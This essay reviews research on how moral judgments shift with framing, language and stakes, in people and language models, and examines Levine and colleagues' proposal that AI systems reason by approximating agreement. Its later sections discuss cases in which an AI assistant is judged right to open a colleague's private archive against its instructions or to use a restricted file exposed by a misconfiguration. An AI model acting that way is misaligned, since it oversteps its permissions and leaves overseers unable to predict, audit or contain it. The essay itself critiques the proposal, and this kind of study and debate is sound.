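The language a dilemma is written in is even harder to defend as a reason for changing one's mind. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language than in their native one. Their answers to the switch case hardly changed. A 2021 meta-analysis by Riccardo Circi and colleagues, *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, supports the finding that people accept more sacrifices of this kind in a foreign language.

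One explanation is that a foreign language weakens the emotional force of the story and lets people think more carefully about the consequences. Michał Białek, Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Bertram Gawronski (2019) found evidence against the second part in an experiment using the CNI model, where a foreign language made people less sensitive to both norms and consequences. People may accept more sacrifices in a foreign language because the prohibition on killing influences them less, not because they care more about saving lives.

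### Principles that suit one's politics

People may also choose whichever principle gives the answer they want. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann and colleagues asked Americans about sacrificing one man to save 100 musicians. Some participants were asked about sacrificing Tyrone Payton to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and others about sacrificing Chip Ellsworth III to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested that the first man was black and the second was white.

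Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, while conservatives treated the two men about the same. In a story about military attacks that killed civilians as a side effect, conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi fighters killed American ones. In both experiments, people could defend their answer with a respectable principle, either that it is wrong to kill the innocent or that saving more lives can justify it, but they applied these principles selectively.

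This differs from the war dilemma, where participants gave less protection to people who had supported the fighting. Most people would openly say that volunteers accept risks that conscripts do not, but few would say that a man's race should determine whether he may be killed to save an orchestra. When Uhlmann and colleagues gave the same people both stories, participants tended to follow the principle they had used in the first one, evidently because they thought the two cases deserved the same answer. Their answer to both therefore depended on which man they had read about first.

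### The reasons people give

If people switch principles to suit themselves, or respond to details they haven't noticed, their explanations should often fail to match their judgments. Hauser and colleagues found this in a large web study of trolley cases. When the researchers asked people why they had judged two cases differently, most could not give a reason that accounted for the difference.

Audun Dahl and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion through long interviews. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Moral decision making is rife with internal conflict, say developmental psychologists*, they talked to 432 adolescents, college students and other adults about the switch and footbridge cases. In both cases, people gave reasons that were consistent with their decisions. Besides the number of lives, they mentioned the value of each life, individual rights, guilt, how others would react,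 and how far each person was already involved in the situation. People found even the switch case very hard, and many said they would feel horrible whatever they did.

In the interviews, the same people brought up lives and rights in both the switch and footbridge cases. This suggests that people do not move between frameworks as completely as their verdicts imply. The interviews are also good evidence against the idea that people judge the switch case by reasoning and the footbridge case by a gut reaction they can't explain. Dahl thinks people who disagree often weigh the same principles but prioritize them differently.

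Dahl's results are compatible with those of Hauser and colleagues because his interviews reveal which considerations people have in mind, while Hauser and colleagues asked what makes one consideration outweigh another. For example, a woman may explain that she would divert the trolley because five lives are worth more than one, and that she would not push the man because he has a right to live. Both reasons are sensible, but the man on the side track has a right to live too, and she may have no idea why that right counted for less.

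A reason that fits a person's judgment may still not be what led them to it. A participant in Uhlmann's experiment could have given an excellent argument for sacrificing Chip without mentioning race, even if race had influenced their judgment.

### Consistent within a setting, inconsistent between settings

People can be highly consistent in the war dilemma and still change their minds because of order, wording or language. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that this happens because a person builds a ranking of outcomes for each situation, uses it for as long as the situation stays the same, and then discards it. When participants learned that the civilians had supported the war, they built a new ranking and followed it just as consistently as the old one.

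Guzmán and colleagues emphasize that consent is a good reason for a new ranking. But if people build rankings on the spot, a bad reason could also produce a new one. Suppose a woman gives civilians a weight of 0.8 when she reads about the war in her native language and 0.5 when she reads about it in a foreign one. She could have a perfect GARP record in each language, and the check would not detect anything wrong because it compares only choices within one setting.

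The 21 versions of the war dilemma kept almost everything constant except the numbers, and participants finished both rounds in about 15 minutes. The experiments that found inconsistency changed things that Guzmán and colleagues held fixed, such as the wording of the options or whether people saw an alternative, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A direct test would repeat the war dilemma in two languages, or describe the options to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths. If people satisfied GARP each time but gave civilians a different weight, their judgments would be internally consistent but would still depend arbitrarily on the language or wording.

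The idea of temporary rankings can explain any difference between two settings unless it also predicts which details will change the rankings. Guzmán and colleagues predicted the direction of the change for consent, and the data confirmed it. But their theory does not predict that a foreign language would make people more willing to push a man off a footbridge.

Their evidence also comes from a single sitting. In the kidney studies, some people's decision models changed between sessions, although the researchers had not changed the kind of choice. Someone might therefore rank soldiers and civilians one way throughout Monday's session and another way throughout Thursday's. She would pass the test on both days, and only comparing the two days would reveal the change.

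## How language models' judgments shift compared with people's

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give different verdicts when a detail of a dilemma changes. They are in one respect easier to test than people, because a researcher can give the same model both versions of a dilemma many times, starting afresh each time so one answer cannot influence the next. But companies often replace their models, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. Most of the models in these studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

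### Early tests on exceptions to rules

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked models to predict whether most people would allow an exception to a rule in each of 148 cases. Most cases came from the experiments on cutting in line and on Hank and his neighbour's property, and the rest involved a summer camp that bans cannonballing into the pool. In the line cases, 88% of people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line three hours before a flight.

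InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was right in 64% of cases, barely better than the 61% it would have scored by forbidding every exception. Nearly all its mistakes were in forbidding exceptions that people allowed. Jin and colleagues then had it consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before judging each case. It became less rigid, but its accuracy rose only to 66%. Its F1 score, which penalizes giving the same answer to every case, rose more, from 54 to 64, mostly because of improvement on the cases about waiting in line.

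In other early work, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models resembled people more closely in some studies than in others. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that two older models, both versions of GPT-3.5, reproduced the human tendency to approve of impersonal sacrifices more than personal ones.

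Wu and colleagues also gave their higher- and lower-stakes dilemmas to models from about 2023, and found mixed evidence that the models shifted as people had. People may be saving effort when little is at stake, but a model that answers immediately does about the same amount of computation whatever the stakes. If such a model shifts, it may be imitating how people write about serious cases.

### Outcomes, emotions and relationships

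*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of human and model shifts. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, ranging from a small version of Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader because nothing else will save a group of hostages. They rewrote each dilemma in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the suffering it would relieve, and the third changed the people it would help into relatives or friends.

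They gave each model every version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the two options, and recorded how often the model chose to break the rule. In the original versions, 19 of the 22 models favoured following the rule in most dilemmas. The changes made nearly all the models more likely to break it, mostly by 5–15 percentage points.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing them one version of each. The table gives the average shifts towards breaking the rule, in percentage points. The model averages cover the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations. Anyone can download the open models, while the closed ones are available only through OpenAI or Anthropic.

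| What changed | Hostage dilemma | 15 open models | 7 closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes | 11.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Emotion | A recording captures the hostages' terrified screams | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 4.8 | 6.3 | 12.2 |

On average, models reacted most to outcomes and least to relationships. People did the reverse, but the human sample is too small to establish that order. The 95% confidence intervals for people run from 4 to 13 points for outcomes, 4 to 18 for emotion and 5 to 19 for relationships, so the three effects could easily be equal.

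The participants were mostly European and mostly under 35, and were told to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that relying on intuition could explain why outcomes affected people's judgments least, since dual-process theory links judging by outcomes to slow deliberation. But in the studies that Rehren combined, encouraging intuition or deliberation had almost no effect on consequence-based judgment.

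The amount of text may also have affected the models' judgments. The versions about outcomes and emotion were about 10–12 words longer than the originals on average, while the versions about relationships changed only a few words. Sauter and Schirmer did not test the effect of adding a morally irrelevant sentence, so they cannot rule out that the extra text caused part of the shift.

None of the three changes is enough to show a framework shift. The version about outcomes, for instance, adds a benefit, which would raise the score for breaking the rule even if the weights stayed the same. The emotional versions moved people towards breaking the rule, whereas Bartels's vivid descriptions of the harm an act would *cause* had the opposite effect. Vivid writing therefore seems to favour whichever side it describes.

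The averages obscure large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to emotion and relationships than to outcomes. GPT-5.1 shifted by only about 4–5 points in each case, and letting it reason before answering changed those averages by less than 1.5 points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally shifted less than their predecessors, while newer versions of Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

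Some differences between the models and people depended on the dilemma's subject. When a dilemma included a direct order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three changes shifted people's judgments a lot but hardly affected the models' judgments. Sauter and Schirmer think this is because developers train models to follow instructions. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when they read about the harm a ban would prevent, but some models reversed their answers completely.

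### Matching people on the original cases

A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still react differently to changes in them. The original hostage dilemma involves strangers, so an answer to it doesn't show how much weight someone gives to family. Suppose a woman and a model both give killing the leader a score of −1 and refuse. If the hostages were her family, she would add 3 and approve, while the model would add nothing and still refuse. A researcher who used only the original dilemma would count the model as a perfect match.

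The next table shows both kinds of agreement for four models. For the original cases, Sauter and Schirmer sorted the answers to each dilemma into three categories (for breaking the rule, against it or divided) and counted how often the model's answers and those of the people surveyed fell into the same category. The other columns give the correlations between human and model shifts, which are high when the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the model's most.

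| Model | Agreement on original cases | Outcomes | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o mini matched people best on the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched them about as often as random guessing among three categories would. But OpenHermes's responses to outcomes and emotion were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were.

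These correlations are too uncertain to rank the models. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. If equal numbers of people read each of the four versions, each version had about 33 readers, and the human shift on any one dilemma would have a standard error of about 12 points, roughly as large as the average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do would therefore have a correlation well below 1.

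A percentage also means something different for a model than for a group. If 60% of people would kill the gang leader, each person may be sure of their answer, but a model that kills him 60% of the time is giving inconsistent answers. A model that always gave the majority's answer would look more extreme than the group without being more extreme than a typical member. The same problem affects a finding from a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, cited in the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Large models broadly agreed with people about Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas, but had almost deterministic preferences where people's answers were more graded.

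### Inaction and the word "no"

Some shifts come from how a researcher asks the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they began with 285 Americans, 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question to swap what "yes" and "no" meant could reverse their advice. In the group problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

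Both biases also appeared when the researchers used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?". They seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

The CNI research showed that a preference for inaction can look like rule-based judgment. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates this preference by describing each of 218 dilemmas in two ways. In one version of a story about a badly injured deer, a friend will kill the deer only if you ask him to. In the other, he will kill it unless you stop him. Someone who does nothing both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so neither a wish to end its suffering nor a wish to keep it alive explains both answers.

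The eight models in this study did nothing both times in 6–55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The rate was 11% for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the smaller one, and 16.5% and 27% for the larger and smaller versions of Qwen3.5, the newest model in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it acted both times in 23% of the dilemmas, and acting both times is just as inconsistent as doing nothing both times. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. In random samples from the larger set, the models did nothing both times in an average of 17% of dilemmas, compared with 30% of the chosen ones.

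Newer models have biases about "yes" and "no" as well. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked questions in pairs, so that "yes" meant choosing the greater good in one and "no" meant choosing it in the other. If a model chooses the greater good with probability *p*₁ in the first form and *p*₂ in the second, then

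moral leaning = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 leans slightly towards the greater good (0.2) but has a strong pull towards "yes" (0.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, had a pull of −0.91, close to the maximum towards "no". About three-quarters of this came from the word itself and the rest from the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on this test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly tended to give whichever answer meant approval or agreement (0.42).

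The models still had fairly stable moral leanings. Huang also asked them to rate each option on a scale and, separately, to state a decision in their own words. For a typical model, the two sets of results correlated at 0.87.

These biases cast doubt on older comparisons with people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Sauter and Schirmer reduced the problem by averaging over formats and orders, but they may not have removed it, because Huang found that such biases are largest when a model is nearly undecided. A detail that makes a model less decided could therefore also make it more sensitive to how the question is presented.

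### Reasoning and reported frameworks

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compares the responses of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 to 100 scenarios with reasoning turned on and off (or, for Gemini, reduced to a minimum). Each model gave a verdict and chose a label for the ethical framework behind it. Changing the mode altered the verdict in 1–9% of scenarios and the label in 9–19%. The models chose "utilitarian" or "deontological" at least three-quarters of the time and rarely chose "contractualist".

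When Madur asked models the same question three times in the same mode, the framework label varied in 4–22% of scenarios. Many of the changes that make reasoning seem to shift models' frameworks more often than their verdicts may therefore be noise. Like a person's explanation, a label also does not prove how a model reached its answer.

Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MoReBench*, scored models' reasoning rather than their verdicts and also found that the models favored utilitarian and Kantian frameworks. Chiu and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training. Training can create such a preference. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on example answers to requests for help with harassment or illegal acts. When consequentialist principles had shaped those answers, the model later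 agreed more with general consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones.

### Testing for the right considerations

A model might give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as a bias toward the word "no". In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They call for tests that try to expose failures as well as tests that look for competence. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, gives the example of an AI model that decides who receives an organ transplant. Its decisions should depend on the patients' medical need, not on the order in which a form lists them.

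Many comparisons cannot separate relevant from irrelevant influences on moral judgments. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, report that ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave rule-based answers to some of 12 dilemmas and consequence-based answers to others. The dilemmas ranged from trolleys to lying on a résumé, so the results do not show which differences between them affected the answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used a more controlled design, varying how serious a crime was and how close the witness was to the culprit. The results resembled earlier findings that people are more willing to report serious crimes and less willing to report someone close to them, but the researchers did not give the same scenarios to people.

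Even well-controlled tests are usually easier for a model than real use. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that existing tests point out the morally important features in advance. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may bury the crucial fact in a long story or leave it out.

A shift of the right size does not prove competence either. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the difference in a small Llama 3.1 model's internal activity between the original and rewritten dilemmas. By adding or subtracting that difference while the model was answering, they could make it react more or less strongly to the rewritten versions. Adding it also made the model more willing to break rules in the original dilemmas, which contained none of the new details about outcomes, suffering or relatives.

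## Whether AI systems should copy human switching

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should vary their method of moral reasoning with the situation, as people seem to do. In one of their cases, an AI assistant helping a team prepare a product launch needs an old work email to solve a problem. The only copy is in the private archive of a team member who is travelling and unreachable for days. The assistant's instructions generally rule out searching colleagues' archives, but without the email the team could lose $1.2 million in bonuses.

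The table shows four possible targets for designers who want to learn from human judgment, and how each would affect the assistant.

| What the designers aim for | What the assistant would do about Chloe's email |
|---|---|
| The verdicts people give | Whatever most people would approve of in this case |
| The way people switch | Follow the privacy rule when little is at stake, and consider exceptions at the point where people start to |
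| The aim that switching may serve | Whatever everyone affected would agree to, using the method that best finds this out |
| Fixed rules chosen for other reasons | Leave the archive alone, because people can easily predict and check this |

A system trained on popular verdicts could do well on familiar cases and still respond wrongly when a detail changes, as some models did in Sauter and Schirmer's tests. People's judgments also shift with the order of questions and the use of a foreign language, and a system that copied how people switch would copy these effects too. Designers would also have to choose whom to copy, since only about a third of Trujillo and colleagues' participants moved from a rule to an imagined bargain as the stakes rose. Levine and colleagues think the aim is agreement.

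### The argument for approximating agreement

Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems increasingly make decisions that affect people with conflicting interests and values.
2. A fair way to settle such conflicts is to do what the people affected would agree to, because then nobody imposes their own values on the rest.
3. Working out the ideal agreement usually takes more time, computing and information than an AI system has.
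4. Cheaper methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, often lead to much the same result.
5. An AI system should therefore choose a method for each case, spending more effort when the case is unusual and the stakes are high.

One way to make this precise is to measure the benefit of an arrangement by its Nash product. The AI system then chooses the method with the highest expected value of

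(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of the method),

where the cost includes computing and asking people for information. Suppose that opening the archive would be worth 10 units to the rest of the team, treated as one party, and 5 to Chloe after subtracting something for the intrusion. The product is 50. Obeying the rule leaves both with nothing extra, so the product is 0. If simulating a negotiation costs 8 units more than applying the rule, the simulation is worth it. If the gains were only 2 and 1, it would not be.

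The formula would need changes before a machine could use it. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so designers would have to exclude arrangements that leave people worse off. The result also depends on the choice of units. With gains of 10 and 5, the product is 50, so a simulation that costs 60 is not worthwhile. If designers measure everything in units half as large, the gains become 20 and 10, the product becomes 200 and the cost becomes 120, so the same simulation is worthwhile. Nash's original solution avoids this problem because changing the units never changes which arrangement has the largest product. Levine and colleagues present their formula as only one option, but any version has to compare effort with benefit, and that comparison determines when the system switches.

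Levine and colleagues also tried the idea on DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. DeepSeek R1 answered no when they asked for a bare yes or no about Chloe's email, and again when they told it to apply rules. When they told it to simulate a negotiation, it answered yes, on the grounds that Chloe would share in the bonuses and job security and would hardly mind a single look at a work email. In the last version, they told it to choose between the two methods according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. It chose to simulate a negotiation and answered yes, which they count as correct.

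They gave the models 240 cases of this kind. In the easy half, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small benefit to one party, and every method was nearly perfect. In the hard half, breaking it would do little harm and benefit everyone. Rule-following did badly there. Simulated negotiation was nearly perfect but produced the most text. Letting the models choose a method gave results in between.

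The accuracy scores are less informative than they look, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves by working out what would benefit everyone. Breaking the rule was correct in every hard case and wrong in every easy one, so a model could have scored perfectly by simply breaking the rule whenever there was a lot to gain. They also told the models, when negotiating, to treat the bargain as the moral answer and ignore prior assumptions about rights. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when told to and can save effort by doing so selectively, but it does not test whether opening Chloe's archive is right.

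### Other ways to use agreement

An AI system does not have to guess what people would agree to if they have already agreed on how it should behave. Two of the same researchers, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin, had already joined others in criticizing the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy human preferences, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that all stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on.

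Chloe's company could use this approach before anyone needed her email. Staff might agree that an assistant can open work messages with a manager's permission but never personal ones. Chloe would have a say in the standard, which would not change every time someone answered a survey differently. But somebody would have to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if they cannot agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda, not a finished procedure.

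*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns Scanlon's version of contractualism into formal logic. In its example, a home robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The robot is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Each person's reasons have weights, and the robot ignores any reason with a weight below 2. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2. The robot acts on the stronger reason, so it keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, the privacy objection would no longer apply and the robot could tell the partner.

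The robot compares reasons one at a time and never adds them up, because objections in Scanlon's test come from individuals. Even ten relatives with reasons of weight 2 would not outweigh the smoker's privacy. *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus, 2025) describes Sweepy, an earlier contractualist cleaning robot that relied on norms for dealings between pairs of agents. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use general values instead, which they consider more flexible.

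These theories of agreement can give opposite answers. Suppose Chloe is about to leave the company, so she would gain nothing from the launch and lose 1 unit of privacy. Multiplying the team's gain of 10 by her loss of 1 gives a negative product, and she has no reason to accept unless the team compensates her. But on Scanlon's approach, a colleague who might lose his job could have a stronger objection to leaving the archive closed than Chloe has to opening it. Designers who want an AI system to do "what everyone would agree to" must therefore decide what kind of agreement they mean.

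### Whether human judgment is a good guide

Psychologists may discover exactly when people set aside rules without learning whether people are right to do so. Besides citing human behaviour, Levine and colleagues argue that agreement prevents domination, but that argument needs its own defence. Someone who believes in a right to privacy can object that Chloe has not waived hers, and that predicting her consent is different from having it.

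Levine and colleagues could reply that people often act on presumed consent, as doctors do when they treat an unconscious patient. Chloe might also be furious to lose her bonus over an email she would gladly have shared. But doctors act on presumed consent within limits that other people set and can review. The comparison supports letting some AI systems act on presumed consent in some situations, but it does not show that an assistant should decide for itself when those situations arise.

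Public opinion does not clearly support the proposal either. Levine and colleagues developed their instructions on versions of the story about Hank and his neighbour's property, including one where a stranger offers $1 million for replacing a single flower with a plastic one. They count accepting as correct whenever the payment is large and the damage slight. In the original experiment, about 60% of participants rejected every request they read about, although many of them read about smaller payments or worse damage. Levine and colleagues can say that these people followed a rule where a bargain would have been better, but then they are correcting human judgment and cannot also cite it as proof that they are right.

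They also point out that designers with other moral theories could use the same approach. The argument for saving effort gives no reason to prefer agreement to welfare, just as it gives none in the theory about people.

### Unequal bargaining power

Suppose an AI system has to divide a $100 payment between a company and a freelancer. Without a deal, the company could earn $60 elsewhere and the freelancer nothing. The Nash solution gives the company $80 and the freelancer $20, whereas each would get $50 if neither had an alternative. An AI system that calculated the bargain perfectly would therefore give the freelancer less because he, unlike the company, had no alternative.

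Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, but the freelancer may face none of these. A better reply is that contractualists do not have to start from people's actual alternatives. Levine and colleagues mention Scanlon's test and choices behind a "veil of ignorance". Behind the veil, someone who did not know whether they would be the company or the freelancer would want a more even split. But then the fairness comes from how designers set up the negotiation, and they would have to defend that setup separately.

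Participants in research by Roberts-Gaal and colleagues favoured the stronger party in a negotiation, but not when dividing a donation. An AI system that copied both patterns would still need a reason to treat a particular payment as a negotiation or a donation, and companies might prefer to describe everything as a negotiation.

The formal framework has a related weakness. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to set the weights in most cases, or systems to infer them from context. They warn that people who set their own weights could manipulate the result. The smoker's partner, for example, could win by raising the weight of his reason from 2 to 4.

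### Different limits on time and effort

People may use rules partly to save effort, but a language model can simulate a short negotiation in seconds. In the earlier arithmetic about familiar cases, imagining a negotiation was worthwhile for a person only when the loss from a mistake would exceed 40 units. If it took an AI system a hundredth of the effort, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and the system should imagine a negotiation in almost every case. A system that switched where people do would rely on rules in cases where imagining a negotiation was worth the effort.

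Levine and colleagues welcome the difference. They describe a New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. The host has invited all the affected neighbours, and they have agreed to the noise. A police officer who didn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could recommend an exception, which would bring the town closer to what its residents want than a simple rule can.

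However, the neighbours in this example have actually agreed, while the assistant is only guessing what Chloe wants. More computing does not supply the missing facts. If the assistant's guesses are less accurate than the rule, following the rule is better even when simulating a negotiation takes no effort. An AI system may therefore need to rely on rules in cases where people who know each other well do not.

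AI systems also make the same kind of decision far more often than any individual. Levine and colleagues told the models to assume their answer would not set a precedent. One employee might reasonably think this way about one email, but copies of the same assistant in thousands of offices would tend to reason alike. If 10,000 copies each opened an archive and misjudged the owner's wishes 2% of the time, they would open 200 against the owners' wishes. Staff who would forgive a single search might still vote against a policy of allowing such searches. Levine and colleagues include universalization, which would raise this question, among their methods, but their experiment tested only rules and negotiations about single cases.

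### Prediction and auditing

A manager can check whether an assistant has obeyed a ban on opening private archives by reading the access log. If the assistant may open an archive whenever the owner would agree, the manager has to judge whether the owner would have agreed. The assistant's written reasoning may not help much, because it does not prove how the assistant reached its decision.

A flexible system is also easier to manipulate. Someone who wants a confidential file can exaggerate how much depends on it. In another of the hard cases, a fault in a shared drive's settings lets an AI research assistant read a file in a restricted folder, and the data would help win a $1 million grant. Levine and colleagues consider it correct to use the data. A security team would probably want the assistant to report the fault and leave the file alone, because an assistant that exploits faults is hard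 to contain.

Fixed rules also have problems, because nobody can write a rule that anticipates every case. Levine and colleagues give the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". It might be fine for an ordinary car to pass the sign if it is bringing medical staff, but not for an ambulance if its driver is visiting friends. A self-driving car that followed the sign literally would get both cases wrong. An AI system that understands why people agreed to a rule can also detect when the rule no longer serves its purpose, for example because the emergency is over.

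Designers can combine the two approaches by separating advice from action. An assistant could reason freely about what Chloe would accept and recommend an exception, but leave the decision to someone with authority over the archive. In its simulated negotiation, DeepSeek R1 considered going to senior management but rejected the idea because it would cause delay. Some delay may be reasonable if it keeps the assistant predictable. People might agree to strict rules for AI systems because they can check whether the systems follow them, so a contractualist has no general reason to oppose such rules.

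The cigarette example suggests another partial solution, because an auditor can trace the robot's silence to the numbers 3 and 2 and see that consent would have changed the result. But the auditor still has to check whether those numbers represent what the two people care about.

### Whom people trust

A company might choose a style of moral reasoning because customers trust it. In one of the experiments in Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, 219 Americans read about one person who approved of pushing the man off the footbridge and another who said that killing is simply wrong. Participants then imagined a game in which they could send money to each person. The money would grow in value, and the recipient could return part of it. Participants sent 63% of their money to the person who said killing is wrong and 40% to the person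 who approved of the push. Participants who approved of the push themselves sent similar amounts to both.

FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records a successful repeat of the main finding by Bostyn and Roets, but *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* reports that the finding does not always hold. Trust can also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are* describes a similar game with real money, in which people who judged by the rule seemed more trustworthy than others but were not. Designers could likewise make an AI system sound principled without making it more reliable.

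People's reactions to consequence-based judgment also depend on its type. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 2,086 participants, in which people clearly preferred partners who refused to harm one person for the sake of others. The preference for partners who rejected consequence-based judgment was weaker when the question was whether to help strangers and friends impartially.

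*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021) tested this distinction in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read about leaders who took a position on a dilemma, such as whether to give ventilators to younger patients first or whether to send medicine abroad. A leader's trustworthiness was rated from 1 to 7 by 17,591 participants. In a separate task, 12,638 voted on which leader would control a real charitable donation and be able to keep some of it. The table gives the average ratings and the estimated chance of voting for the utilitarian leader.

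| Type of dilemma | Trust in utilitarian leader | Trust in non-utilitarian leader | Chance of voting for utilitarian leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming some people to help more | 3.35 | 4.95 | 21% |
| Helping everyone impartially | 4.51 | 3.98 | 50% |

The ratings provide stronger evidence than the votes. One planned analysis of the votes found a clear difference between the two types of dilemma, but another did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The results still show that "utilitarian" is too broad a label for predicting trust. But they concern human politicians, and people may want different things from a machine.

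In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that British participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. In a further study, 377 people rated four advisers, each judging three versions of a dilemma in which an armed man will blow up a workplace unless an employee kills a colleague.

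| Adviser | A man must kill one to save 5 | A woman must kill one to save 5 | A man must kill one to save 1,000 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Switches when more lives are at stake | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Switches when the employee is a woman | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

Participants trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing more than the one who switched for a good reason, although they agreed with the two about equally. Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more. But trust in the adviser who always accepted the killing did not differ reliably from trust in the one who switched with the stakes (*p* = 0.125), so the higher trust may reflect the rejection of killing more than consistency. Participants also rated trust before learning that any of the advisers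 might be AI.

People probably prefer decision-makers who follow rules partly because they seem more predictable. PsyPost's *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* reports research in which people no longer preferred rule-based decision-makers once utilitarian ones seemed more predictable. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly says in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making* that someone who judges by consequences might at some point decide to break a rule in dealing with *you*.

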